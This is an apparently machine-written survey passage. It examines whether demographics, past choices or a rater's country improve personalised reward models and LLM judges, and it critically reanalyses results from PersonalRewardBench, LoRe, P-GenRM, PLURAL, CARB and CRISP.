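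Profiles may improve predictions of the average across all raters by making the model's answers vary, rather than by adding knowledge about groups. Without profiles, a model gives much the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, so its average tends towards 0 or 1. Varied answers pull the average towards the middle. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly what share of people would find a text offensive, the models estimated less than 10% for 37% of texts without demographics and for 27% with them. The true share was below 10% for 17% of texts. Random profiles might correct this overconfidence just as well.

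The data also suggest how much any model could gain. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people who judged the same text. Two raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and sharing a demographic group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points. That sounds negligible, but agreement is an insensitive measure. If shares p1 and p2 of two equal groups call a text offensive, raters from the same group agree more often than raters from different groups by an average of

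(p1 − p2)².

A gap of 0.031 therefore corresponds to groups that typically differ by about 18 points.

Even a difference of 18 points rarely changes which judgement is more common in a group. On about 17% of the texts, the raters split somewhere between 40–60 and 60–40. If those splits are spread evenly and two groups differ by 18 points on every text, a model that predicted each group's majority judgement would gain nearly four points on those texts and less than one point overall. The gain could be larger if the groups differ most on the most divisive texts. But with differences of this size, the near-zero results for individuals are about what one would expect even from a model that used the labels well.

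The studies disagree about which attribute is most informative. Race was the best single demographic predictor in Fleisig and colleagues' test. In Zhang and Çöltekin's network, raters with similar vectors shared an education level 2.9 times as often as expected by chance, and a race 1.4 times as often. These ratios aren't comparable, because two random raters in the toxicity data share a race 59% of the time, so the ratio for race can't exceed 1.7. The increases for the two attributes are about equal when each is measured as a fraction of its largest possible increase.

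### More attributes in the prompt

A trained model can learn to ignore a label that doesn't help, but a prompted model has only the associations from its earlier training, which can make its predictions worse. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, using every combination of the available attributes. They measured agreement with human raters by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

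Adding demographics to the prompt helped or hurt depending on the task and the model. It helped most with toxicity, where the data came from the same source as in the three earlier studies. Giving the rater's LGBTQ status and politics raised Mistral's kappa from 0.276 to 0.323, and giving age, LGBTQ status and the importance of religion raised Qwen's from 0.157 to 0.294, but DeepSeek did best without any demographics. Four of the five models also did best without them on politeness, where mentioning race cut Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. On a task about which emotion a person had felt, age raised Mistral's accuracy by 12.9 points, while every profile made Gemma less accurate.

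Agreement was generally highest with one to three attributes and never highest with all eight. This is weaker evidence against long profiles than it looks, because Kamruzzaman and colleagues report the best result for each number of attributes. Eight attributes give 8 single-attribute prompts, 28 pairs and 56 triples, but only one prompt with all eight. The best of 56 noisy results will usually beat a single one even if all the prompts are equally good. A fairer test would choose the combination using some raters and measure agreement on others.

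A developer can't easily tell in advance which attributes to include. Kamruzzaman and colleagues ranked the attributes by how strongly they predicted the human ratings and compared that ranking with how much each attribute helped the language models. None of the 25 correlations, one for each model and task, was statistically significant.

### Groups that gain and groups that lose

An average effect near zero can hide gains for some groups and losses for others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested for this in 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, using the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness data from *Beyond Demographics*. For each text, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five points of a rating scale with the distribution of ratings from a group's members. Their similarity score is 1 when the two distributions match and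 0 when they are at opposite ends of the scale.

Without a profile in the prompt, the models' ratings were closer to those of white raters than of Black or Asian raters, with a few exceptions, and closest to those of people with a college degree. Adding a profile moved the ratings of 10 of 11 base models (models trained only to predict text) closer to those of the group it named. Of 12 models further trained to follow instructions, the kind people normally use as judges, five improved, five got worse and two didn't change.

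The losses were concentrated among minority groups and in ratings of offensiveness. Telling an instruction-tuned model that the rater was Black lowered the similarity between its ratings and those of Black raters by 0.074, equivalent to moving 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction on the rating scale. The loss was 0.035 for both Asian raters and women, and 0.087 for Black women. Larger models matched human ratings better overall, but they gained no more from profiles than smaller ones.

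The next table shows why this happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, it compares how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the average for all raters with how far the group's profile shifted the instruction-tuned models' predictions.

| Group | Actual difference from all raters | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
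| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as offensive as everyone else did, but the models predicted that women would find them more offensive. For Black raters, the models predicted the correct direction of the difference but overstated it by about half. The models also rated emails as much less polite than people did. Most profiles raised the models' politeness ratings, which could bring them closer to people's ratings even when the stereotype was wrong. For example, the profile for Asian raters raised the ratings, although these raters had given lower ratings than average.

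*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports similar failures in prompting experiments. Prompts with a persona were the least consistent of the strategies it compared and often the worst, and they represented people over 50 poorly.

Training on real judgements may avoid some of this harm. Adding demographics and survey answers to Fleisig and colleagues' model reduced its error from 0.89 to 0.73 for raters in the group a comment targeted. This reduction is nearly as large as the one for all raters, even though these groups supplied less of the training data. Very small groups remain hard to assess. Zhang and Çöltekin's hate-speech test included only 64 judgements from non-binary raters, and they warn against reading much into the scores for such groups.

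It is unclear whether prompted judges harm the same groups when they choose between AI answers. A stereotype that raises every offensiveness rating equally would cancel out in a comparison, but one about what a group likes to read would not. The overall accuracies on PersonalRewardBench don't show differences between groups. For example, the 70B judge's loss of about half a point could combine a two-point gain for half the raters with a three-point loss for the other half.

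## Prediction tests with a rater's own past choices

A rater's earlier choices are more direct evidence of their taste than their age or education, and a chatbot developer can collect these choices without a questionnaire. Whether they improve predictions depends heavily on the model's earlier training. They improve the predictions of an LLM judge that hasn't been trained on the dataset. In most tests on human data, though, they add about a point or less to a pooled reward model, and the larger gains that some papers report may have other causes.

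### Results on PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues ran the widest comparison on PersonalRewardBench, their collection of difficult pairs from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They used Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, both as LLM judges and as the starting point for trained reward models. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. SynthesizeMe turns a rater's past choices into a written persona and a few worked examples. For the judge with SynthesizeMe, the table shows the most accurate of up to five versions of the prompt.

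| Method | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without past choices | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 54.8 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 55.2 | 57.8 |
| GPO | 53.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | – | 58.3 | 58.2 | – |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | – | 56.8 | 54.2 | – |
| Pooled reward model | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
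| Pooled model with personas | 69.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Pooled model with personas and examples | 66.6 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

For the judges and GPO, the 95% margins of error are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.2 points on PRISM. For the other models, they are 5 to 6 points on Chatbot Arena and about 1.7 points on PRISM.

Past choices improved the 70B judge by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues report 4.4 points for Arena, which matches the judge's lead over one that already had notes on the user from earlier conversations. The PRISM gain came from the best version of the prompt, which contained only examples. The full method, with persona and examples, improved the judge by 2.6 points. The 3B judge hardly improved on either dataset.

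It is less clear that the judges learned anything about the individual rater. On PRISM, the written persona alone made the 70B judge half a point worse, so the improvement came from the examples. Another rater's examples might have helped as much, by showing the judge what the task looks like and what PRISM's raters generally prefer. On Chatbot Arena, the persona alone improved the 8B judge by 3.7 points but made the 70B judge 3 points worse.

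Ryan and colleagues also tried seven judges from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. SynthesizeMe improved 12 of the 14 results, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The two exceptions were on Chatbot Arena, with Google's newest models at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy there fell from 68.1%, about the same as the 8B pooled model's, to 66.4% when it was given past choices. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google had trained it on the public Arena data. If so, it had already learned what Arena users tend to like, and examples of their choices added little.

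The pooled reward models beat every judge in the table. Adding personas to them changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points in either direction, well within the margins of error. Across all versions with personas, with or without examples, accuracy changed by an average of −0.1 points on Chatbot Arena and −0.5 on PRISM. The margins of error imply that the Arena part has about 300 test pairs, so one point there is about three pairs.

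This is the closest the benchmark comes to a fair test, because both kinds of model trained on the same comparisons. But the model given personas had limited opportunity to learn to use them. Many raters had too little data to create a persona, so only 59% of the PRISM training pairs and 18% of the Arena pairs included one.

GPO, VPL and PAL scored 3 to 10 points below the pooled model on PRISM and 8 to 15 points below it on Chatbot Arena. This doesn't mean that information about the rater made predictions worse, because the pooled model had much more data for learning what people in general prefer. The other three methods need several past choices from each rater, so Ryan and colleagues trained them on the filtered benchmark, with 280 training raters from PRISM and 23 from Chatbot Arena. At the benchmark's average number of pairs per rater, that is about 6,500 pairs from PRISM and 235 from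 Chatbot Arena. The pooled model trained on the unfiltered data, which has 43,532 pairs from PRISM (about seven times as many) and 23,025 from Chatbot Arena (about a hundred times as many).

### How the baseline changes the result

The same accuracy can count as a gain or a loss, depending on the baseline. The next table compares the 70B judge, when given examples of the rater's choices, with three baselines from the same paper, in percentage points.

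| Baseline | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| The same judge without past choices | +5.3 | +3.4 |
| GPO | +3.9 | +2.1 |
| Pooled reward model | −9.5 | −5.7 |

A rater's past choices reflect both that rater's own tastes and what the dataset's raters generally like, which the pooled model has already learned. A paper that compared the judge only with an unaided judge and with earlier personalised methods would report a clear improvement, but some of it could come from these shared preferences.

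The unaided judge is still the relevant baseline for a developer with no preference data from their users. Ryan and colleagues recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges. For developers with thousands of comparisons from the right population, they describe a pooled reward model as a strong baseline to train before adding personalisation.

### LoRe's gains in a second test

Bose and colleagues reported large gains over a pooled model with LoRe, which gives each rater personal weights on shared scoring components. They split the PRISM raters with at least six conversations into 643 seen and 643 unseen raters, with fewer than four training examples each on average. They also used human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, with 20 seen raters who supplied 100 or 150 training pairs each and 20 unseen raters who supplied 50 each.

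Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, later tested LoRe and other methods on the same two datasets. Like Bose and colleagues, they treated half of the raters as unseen and averaged over 20 random splits. Their results, in percent, are very different.

| Data | Pooled, original test | LoRe, original test | Pooled, second test | LoRe, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 62.5 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 63.0 |
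| Reddit, 100 pairs per seen rater | 60.0 | 65.6 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Reddit, 150 pairs per seen rater | 63.7 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 68.6 |

On PRISM, a gain of 8.5 points became a loss of 1.4. On the Reddit data, gains of 5.6 and 2.8 points both shrank to 0.5. Accuracy typically varied by about a point from one split to another, so an unlucky split can't explain the difference on PRISM.

The most likely explanation is the bug that Eldagla and colleagues report in LoRe's released preprocessing, which appears to have affected the published accuracies. The original PRISM result was surprising anyway. With fewer than four examples from each unseen rater, LoRe reached 71% accuracy, compared with 61% for the pooled model, while VPL and PAL did worse than the pooled model.

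On the Reddit data, a weak baseline probably contributed too. Bose and colleagues fitted their pooled model's 4,096 weights with only 2,000 comparisons. Adding another 1,000 raised its accuracy by 3.7 points, so 2,000 had been too few. Cai and colleagues' pooled model, with the same number of comparisons, did better than LoRe had in the original test. Even the off-the-shelf reward model, which neither team trained further, scored 56.8% in one paper and 62.6% in the other, so the teams must have prepared the data differently.

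The second test also helps explain the low scores of other methods on PersonalRewardBench. When GPO, VPL and a reward model with SynthesizeMe were trained on as much PRISM data as the pooled model, all three came within 0.2 points of it. PAL was still 2.9 points behind. Most of the earlier gap therefore seems to be due to these methods having less training data, but even with equal data they showed no gain over the pooled model.

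Cai and colleagues' own method, meta reward modelling (MRM), was the only one to beat the pooled model on all the data. Like LoRe, it gives each rater weights on shared components, in this case two. Unlike LoRe, it trains the starting weights so that a single adjustment to a new rater's choices will help as much as possible. With the same embeddings as the other methods, the gain was 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 and 1.2 on the Reddit data. The paper's best results, gains of 0.9, 1.8 and 1.6 points, use embeddings from a newer off-the-shelf model, which is 0.8 to 1.8 points more accurate than the older one before any training.

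Even the half-point gain on PRISM may not come from knowing the rater. Accuracy was only slightly lower when Cai and colleagues used one component instead of two. With one component, each rater has a single weight that multiplies every score, which reverses the order of the answers only if the weight is negative. The one-component version therefore ranks answers the same way for almost everyone.

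### P-GenRM's gains

P-GenRM provides the best evidence of a real gain. It uses three of a rater's past choices and generates a scoring rubric before scoring an answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods on PersonalRewardBench by an average of about 2.3 points, and that scoring each answer many times added about 3 more. They trained their own pooled baselines on the unfiltered data, as Ryan and colleagues had done.

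| Method | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2 | 71.1 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| Pooled model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 | 72.1 | 62.8 | 63.7 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| P-GenRM with 24 scorings per answer | 75.9 | – | 68.1 | – |

The average gain is 2.3 points over the pooled model with SynthesizeMe and 3.1 points over the plain pooled model. On PRISM, the gains are about two and a half times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence on Chatbot Arena is weaker because the 8B model's gain is about twice its standard error and the 70B model's is smaller than its standard error.

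However, P-GenRM differs from the pooled model in more than having information about the rater. It learned to write out its reasoning from a much stronger model, OpenAI's o3. Its prompt can also include the criteria that PRISM's raters wrote down, so some of the gain on PRISM may come from those statements rather than the raters' choices. Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed the training stages one at a time and found that each mattered, but all of those versions still received the rater's history. They did not compare P-GenRM with a model that goes through the same training without that history.

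In a test close to swapping in other raters' information, Zhang, Lin and colleagues scored answers using only the preferences of the rater's eight nearest neighbours. Accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%, so the model clearly uses what it receives about the rater. But 57.7% is also well below the pooled model's accuracy, so the neighbours' preferences were worse than no information at all. The drop therefore mainly shows that the wrong profile does harm, and doesn't measure how much the right one helps.

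The further 3 points come mostly from averaging repeated scores. The best setting, which scores 16 times for the rater and eight for similar raters, reached 68.1% on PRISM. Scoring 32 times for the rater alone reached 67.7%. Averaging makes any judge that writes out its reasoning less erratic, so it might well improve a version with no information about the rater too.

P-GenRM may also learn more about the conversation than about the person. The history comes from the rater's earlier turns, some of which may belong to the same conversation. Someone who has just picked the more cautious of two answers about a medical problem may well do so again a minute later, whatever they prefer on other subjects.

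The method's instructions also help a model that hasn't trained on the benchmark. With three past choices and any stated criteria, o3 improved on PRISM from 56.3% unaided to 63.9%, only 0.6 points above the 8B pooled model.

### Accuracy with more choices per rater

PRISM has about 20 comparisons per rater, so the gains could be small because the models have too little data on each rater to learn from. If so, accuracy should rise as raters supply more choices.

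On Chatbot Arena, seeing more of a user's past choices improved prediction, at least for a judge. Ryan and colleagues gave the 70B judge between 2 and 15 past choices, and its accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional one. Five were enough to beat the unaided judge. However, each point on the curve includes only users with at least that many choices, so the group of users changes along the curve, and frequent users may be easier to predict for other reasons.

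On PRISM, the judge's accuracy didn't rise in the same way. Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because PRISM's raters held at most six conversations each, so raters with more choices mostly had longer conversations about the same subjects. If they are right, choices spread across many subjects reveal more about a person than the same number made in one conversation.

On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM was right 59.8% of the time with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that three choices are the fewest that can show whether a preference is consistent. But with one or two choices, P-GenRM did worse than the pooled model, which uses no past choices. A well-trained model could ignore an uninformative choice, so the low scores are probably due more to the training than to a lack of information about the rater.

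Bose and colleagues found that VPL and PAL barely changed as new raters supplied more examples, but in Cai and colleagues' test, all the methods compared improved steadily. GPO and VPL did better than LoRe when examples were scarce, and LoRe caught up only when there were more. This fits the methods' design, since GPO and VPL have already learned from other people how to interpret a new rater's choices.

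Training a separate model for each person needs the most data. *EXACT* (2026) tests this as a baseline on ten PRISM raters with about 20 pairs each. Accuracy was 49.6%, 54.8% and 58.9% with three different language models. These figures are very uncertain because the test set was a fifth of the pairs, or about 40 in all, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points.

Community Alignment is better suited to this question because its median rater made 67 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, also provide a demographically balanced subset of raters with at least ten conversations each. Eldagla and colleagues used the dataset to compare LoRe with their own model, which adds a personal deviation to a shared component. For unseen raters, they froze the shared component and learned only the deviation, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 pairs. With three pairs per choice, 50 pairs may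 represent only 17 choices.

They also varied the number of components from 1 to 20. With one component, LoRe is a pooled model, which is the right baseline, because each rater's weights must sum to 1 and so every rater has the same single weight. Removing the personal deviations from their own model barely changed its accuracy, so PRISM's few comparisons per rater don't fully explain the lack of a gain there. However, both LoRe and this model use frozen embeddings, and a model that adapted its embeddings might detect personal preferences that they miss.

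### Raters who are harder to predict

Even with an average gain near zero, the models could serve some people badly. To find these people, Cai and colleagues ranked PRISM's raters by how accurately their choices were predicted. With MRM, accuracy averaged 38% for the worst-predicted tenth of raters, 43% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. The team describes such raters as hard to learn and designed part of its training method to help them.

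Chance alone could produce these figures. Suppose every rater's choices can be predicted with a true accuracy of 65%, and each rater has ten test pairs, about half of what a typical PRISM rater supplied. By chance, only 3 or 4 of the 10 predictions will be correct for some raters. The worst tenth of raters would average 37%, the worst fifth 44% and the worst half 53%, almost exactly as in the paper. Ten pairs per person are too few to rule out moderate differences between raters, but these results aren't evidence of any.

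The same applies to P-GenRM's accuracy across 50 clusters of raters with similar preferences, which ranged from 58% to 75%. The standard deviation across clusters was 4.0 points, and chance alone would give about 4.7 for a cluster of the median size (105 comparisons). Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't favour the larger clusters. The data are consistent with that, but a small cluster has too few comparisons to detect a difference of a few points.

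Research on how people judge single texts offers better evidence of such differences. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict each rater's own label instead of the majority's. The models were more accurate for raters who tended to agree with others. Accuracy had no statistically significant positive association with the number of judgements a rater had supplied. These are correlations, and raters who agree with others may be easier to predict because they are more careful. But if the pattern holds for AI answers, past choices would be least useful for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

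### Predicting scores instead of choices

Past judgements can improve a prediction without changing which answer the model puts first. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a pooled reward model on PRISM and then fitted a straight line for each rater,

predicted score = a_i · r(x, y) + b_i,

where b_i reflects how generous rater i is and a_i how widely they spread their scores. A line fitted to a few ratings is unreliable, so Raj pulled each rater's values towards the average, more strongly where they were more uncertain. The typical error on PRISM's 100-point scale fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points.

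Pairwise accuracy didn't change, because a line with a positive slope keeps a rater's answers in the same order. The predicted probabilities improved, and log loss on the test pairs fell by 5.7%. But the median pair hardly changed, and a minority of unusual raters accounted for most of the improvement.

When Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers, most of the reduction in score error remained. This remaining reduction comes from knowing how generous each rater is, which doesn't help predict their choices. Demographics couldn't replace the ratings here. Of six recorded attributes, only gender had a statistically significant link with either value, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in generosity.

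## Tests with country and culture

Most research on culture and reward models tests whether a model produces or rewards answers typical of a country, not whether knowing a rater's country helps predict that rater's choices. A model can match a country's majority and still be wrong for everyone there who disagrees. Knowing the country also adds nothing to the prediction when the country's majority and the pooled majority prefer the same answer.

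### Raters' choices in seven countries

The most direct test uses real choices from PRISM. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) picked seven countries with more than 20 raters each, leaving out the US and the UK, which they treat as the majority. For each country, they further trained two off-the-shelf reward models on 85% of the raters and tested them on the other 15%. One is a small, older model from the OpenAssistant project, and the other is the newer Tülu 3, which has 8 billion parameters. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

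| Country | OpenAssistant, off the shelf | OpenAssistant, country data | Tülu 3, off the shelf | Tülu 3, country data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| South Africa | 64.1 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| New Zealand | 56.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 65.7 |
| Australia | 59.6 | 59.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Mexico | 51.6 | 60.9 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Israel | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Canada | 60.4 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
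| Average | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.6 | 62.9 |

Country data improved the weaker model by 3.6 points and the stronger one by 0.3. If the weaker model had mainly learned national preferences, the stronger one should have gained more. It seems more likely that the weaker model learned what PRISM's raters generally like, which the stronger model had mostly learned already. Training a model on the same number of comparisons from other countries would have separated the two explanations, but Oh and colleagues didn't do this.

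The results for single countries are too noisy to interpret on their own. Mexico's accuracies are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs, which would give a margin of error of about 9 points if the pairs were independent. The true margin is probably larger, since the pairs likely come from a handful of people. New Zealand is the only country where both models improved by more than a point, and in South Africa both got worse.

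The paper's own training method tries to isolate what is distinctive about a country. It drops most pairs on which the off-the-shelf model already agrees with the rater. It then gives each remaining pair the weight

min(e^((r(x, y+) − r(x, y−))/β), 1),

where r is the off-the-shelf model's score and β controls how sharply the weight falls. With β = 1, a pair counts 0.37 if that model puts the rejected answer one point ahead and 0.05 if it puts it three points ahead. The idea is that mild disagreements may reflect culture, while extreme ones are more likely to be errors or fringe opinions.

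This raised the OpenAssistant model's average to 63.4%, 1.3 points above ordinary training on country data. The chosen settings were the ones that scored best on the test raters, so the improvement may be slightly inflated. With Tülu 3, the best version was only 0.1 points better than ordinary training.

Dropping the agreed pairs without reweighting the rest cut the OpenAssistant model's accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing. The model had trained only on pairs that the off-the-shelf model got wrong, so it learned to reverse that model's judgements. Its accuracy was 63% on test pairs the off-the-shelf model had got wrong and only about 35% on those that model had got right. Disagreement with an off-the-shelf model is therefore a poor way to find cultural preferences, and Oh and colleagues warn against reading these pairs as authentic cultural values.

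### PLURAL's synthetic preferences

PRISM has only nine raters from Japan and one each from Brazil and Malaysia. Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL to cover such countries without recruiting new raters. They started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live, such as whether children should learn obedience or independence, and dropped 18 about facts, habits and personal beliefs. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's population on sex, age and education.

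For each respondent and question group, a language model used the person's survey answers and demographic details to write five requests for advice, each with one answer the person should prefer and one they should reject. A second step expanded the answers to the length of a chatbot's reply. Agarwal and colleagues report a total of about 500,000 pairs, although 2,000 people with 41 question groups each and five pairs per group would give 410,000.

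In one pair, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred answer advises against it. A language model inferred the preference from the respondent's survey answers. In a manual check of 50 pairs, 98% matched those answers.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the synthetic pairs preserved national differences by training a classifier to identify a respondent's country. They used 100 people each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 89% of the time with the original survey answers and 78% with the synthetic pairs.

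The classifier saw many of a person's answers at once, so this result isn't strong evidence that country predicts preferences. Suppose 75% of people in one country and 55% in another choose the first option on each of 41 unrelated questions. Someone who sees all 41 of a person's answers can tell which of the two countries the person is from about nine times in ten. But most people in both countries choose the first option, so knowing the country doesn't improve the prediction of a single answer.

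### Training a chatbot for each country

Agarwal and colleagues next used DPO, which needs no separate reward model, to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They tested the models against GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers that scored 62 societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and planning for the future. Each model answered 900 dilemmas, and an LLM judge scored every answer from 1 to 7. The error is the gap between the model's average score and the country's score, averaged over the nine dimensions.

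Training on PLURAL reduced the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India, from 1.30 points to 0.94). Telling the original chatbot which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Giving it the country's nine GLOBE scores had inconsistent effects. The survey answers also mattered. About 5,000 PLURAL pairs reduced India's error by 18.1%, while about as many pairs written for invented Indian personas reduced it by 7.0%.

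Much of this improvement may not be specific to the country. The five trained chatbots differed from one another by an average of 0.089 points per dimension, while the real country profiles differed by 0.494. If the Indian chatbot is typical, swapping in one of the other four would raise India's error by at most about 0.09 points on average. Training had reduced that error by 0.36 points, so at least three-quarters of the improvement would remain with a chatbot trained for another country.

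Agarwal and colleagues describe this similarity as compression and attribute it to DPO. Training only on the preferred answers preserved up to 30% of the variation between countries, compared with 18% for DPO. They repeated the test for Brazil with two other models, partly because Brazil is further than India from the global average and so harder to match with a generic shift. The error fell in these tests too, but only by 6% to 7%.

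In one test, 104 people compared how their country's PLURAL chatbot and the original Llama answered dilemmas, and picked the answer more typical of values in their country. They favoured the PLURAL version 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the Brazilian result is not clearly different from chance. The dilemmas came from a set of 36 on which the LLM judge had found the largest gaps between the two chatbots, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary dilemmas.

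The evaluators also picked the answer that better matched their own values. This choice is much closer to what a reward model has to predict, but the paper doesn't report the results, on the grounds that the samples were too small to represent a country. An evaluator's own values can differ from their country's. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society values harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

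### The comparison with Community Alignment

Agarwal and colleagues argue that Community Alignment mostly records preferences about generic chatbot answers and reveals little about the values behind those preferences. To test this, they trained the same Llama model on choices by Community Alignment's Indian and Brazilian raters, using only prompts the raters had written. The error fell moderately for India and not at all for Brazil.

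Another 72 evaluators compared the two trained chatbots and found PLURAL's answers more typical 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The overall figure of 57% was not statistically significant.

The paper rules out data volume as an explanation because Community Alignment supplied more training rows than PLURAL (53,988 against 18,096 for India, and 32,648 against 18,157 for Brazil). But a single choice among four answers can produce three rows. If that happened here, Community Alignment's Indian rows represent about 18,000 choices, the same as PLURAL, and its Brazilian rows only about 10,900.

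The test also suits PLURAL's format. PLURAL and the GLOBE dilemmas both involve decisions between conflicting values, while Community Alignment contains ordinary conversations. The result suggests that a chatbot learns less about such dilemmas from Community Alignment. It doesn't show that Community Alignment is less informative about what Indians and Brazilians want from a chatbot, and the choices in that dataset come from people who read the answers. National differences may matter less in everyday conversation, as the YouGov survey of five countries suggested.

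### Reward models as judges of cultural fit

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model recognises the answer that fits a given culture. Its 8,576 prompts cover everyday knowledge, values, safety and idioms in ten cultures, each represented by a language. The model has to pick the one right answer among four, so random guessing scores 25%. A strong language model wrote the right answers with the help of a reference on the culture, and models given a mismatched reference wrote the wrong ones.

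The table compares the best LLM judge, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, with the best trained reward model, Skywork with 27 billion.

| Culture | LLM judge (%) | Trained reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | 83.4 | 78.1 |
| Chinese | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 79.8 | 73.6 |
| Vietnamese | 78.4 | 69.9 |
| Japanese | 78.1 | 76.6 |
| Russian | 78.0 | 71.5 |
| Korean | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Spanish | 72.0 | 69.2 |
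| English | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| Arabic | 69.9 | 67.6 |

Both models did worst on Arabic and best on German. But each culture has its own questions, which may differ in difficulty, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model serves that culture badly. Across models, values were the hardest subject and safety the easiest.

Some models relied on surface cues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues changed the cultural fact in an answer and, separately, its wording, its language or any explicit mention of the culture. The best models' scores moved most when the fact changed. The weaker models reacted more to the superficial changes, so a chatbot trained with them could earn a higher reward by naming the culture more often.

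The researchers then trained judges to write out cultural criteria before choosing. Averaged over CARB and a general multilingual benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter judge improved from 69.9% to 79.6%, and the other base models gained 8 to 16 points. Most of the improvement probably came from the training data. On CARB alone, the 7B judge rose from 62.6% to 78.8%, and an earlier method retrained on comparable data reached 75.5%.

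In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge behaviour in social situations. They collected 1,629 norms from existing resources and used language models to turn them into scenarios from 19 cultures. The scenarios hint at the norms without stating them. In one, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell present. The norm is to open it in front of them, but general reward models preferred an answer that thanked everyone warmly and left opening the present for later.

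To test the models, Yuan and colleagues had chatbots write 16 answers to each scenario and kept the one with the highest reward. On their own test, scored from 1 to 5, random answers averaged 3.60, answers picked by their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 3.92, and answers picked by a general 70-billion-parameter model averaged 3.83. That comparison favours CRISP, because the GPT model that scored the test had also labelled the training data.

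A second test, which some of the same researchers had built for another paper, is more informative because it has its own scenarios and scoring method. The answers CRISP picked scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random answers. All seven general reward models picked answers that scored below random, so the answers they rated best were slightly less likely to fit the culture than random ones.

In both CARB and CRISP, the prompt indicates the culture, so a context-free reward model can use that information. The gains come from teaching the model more about cultures and require no information about the rater. Someone whose preferences differ from their culture's norm, such as a German who would rather open presents in private, therefore still gets the standard answer for that culture.

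### Identity in the prompt

If the prompt doesn't reveal the user's culture, a developer could add the user's identity to the prompt. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this on open reward models, mostly with groups inside the US. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question. Elle then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with each group's answers. The match depended more on the model than on the group. On PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

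The groups ranked in a fairly similar order across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. On the US surveys, the models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. This match may not reflect similar opinions, because a model that scores all answers about the same gives each a similar percentage, which resembles a divided group more than a united one.

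Adding a description of the group had very little effect, whether as a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member or a survey question with its answer filled in. Most models matched the group better without the description. But these reward models had never trained on such descriptions, so the result is weak evidence about a reward model trained with identity as an input.

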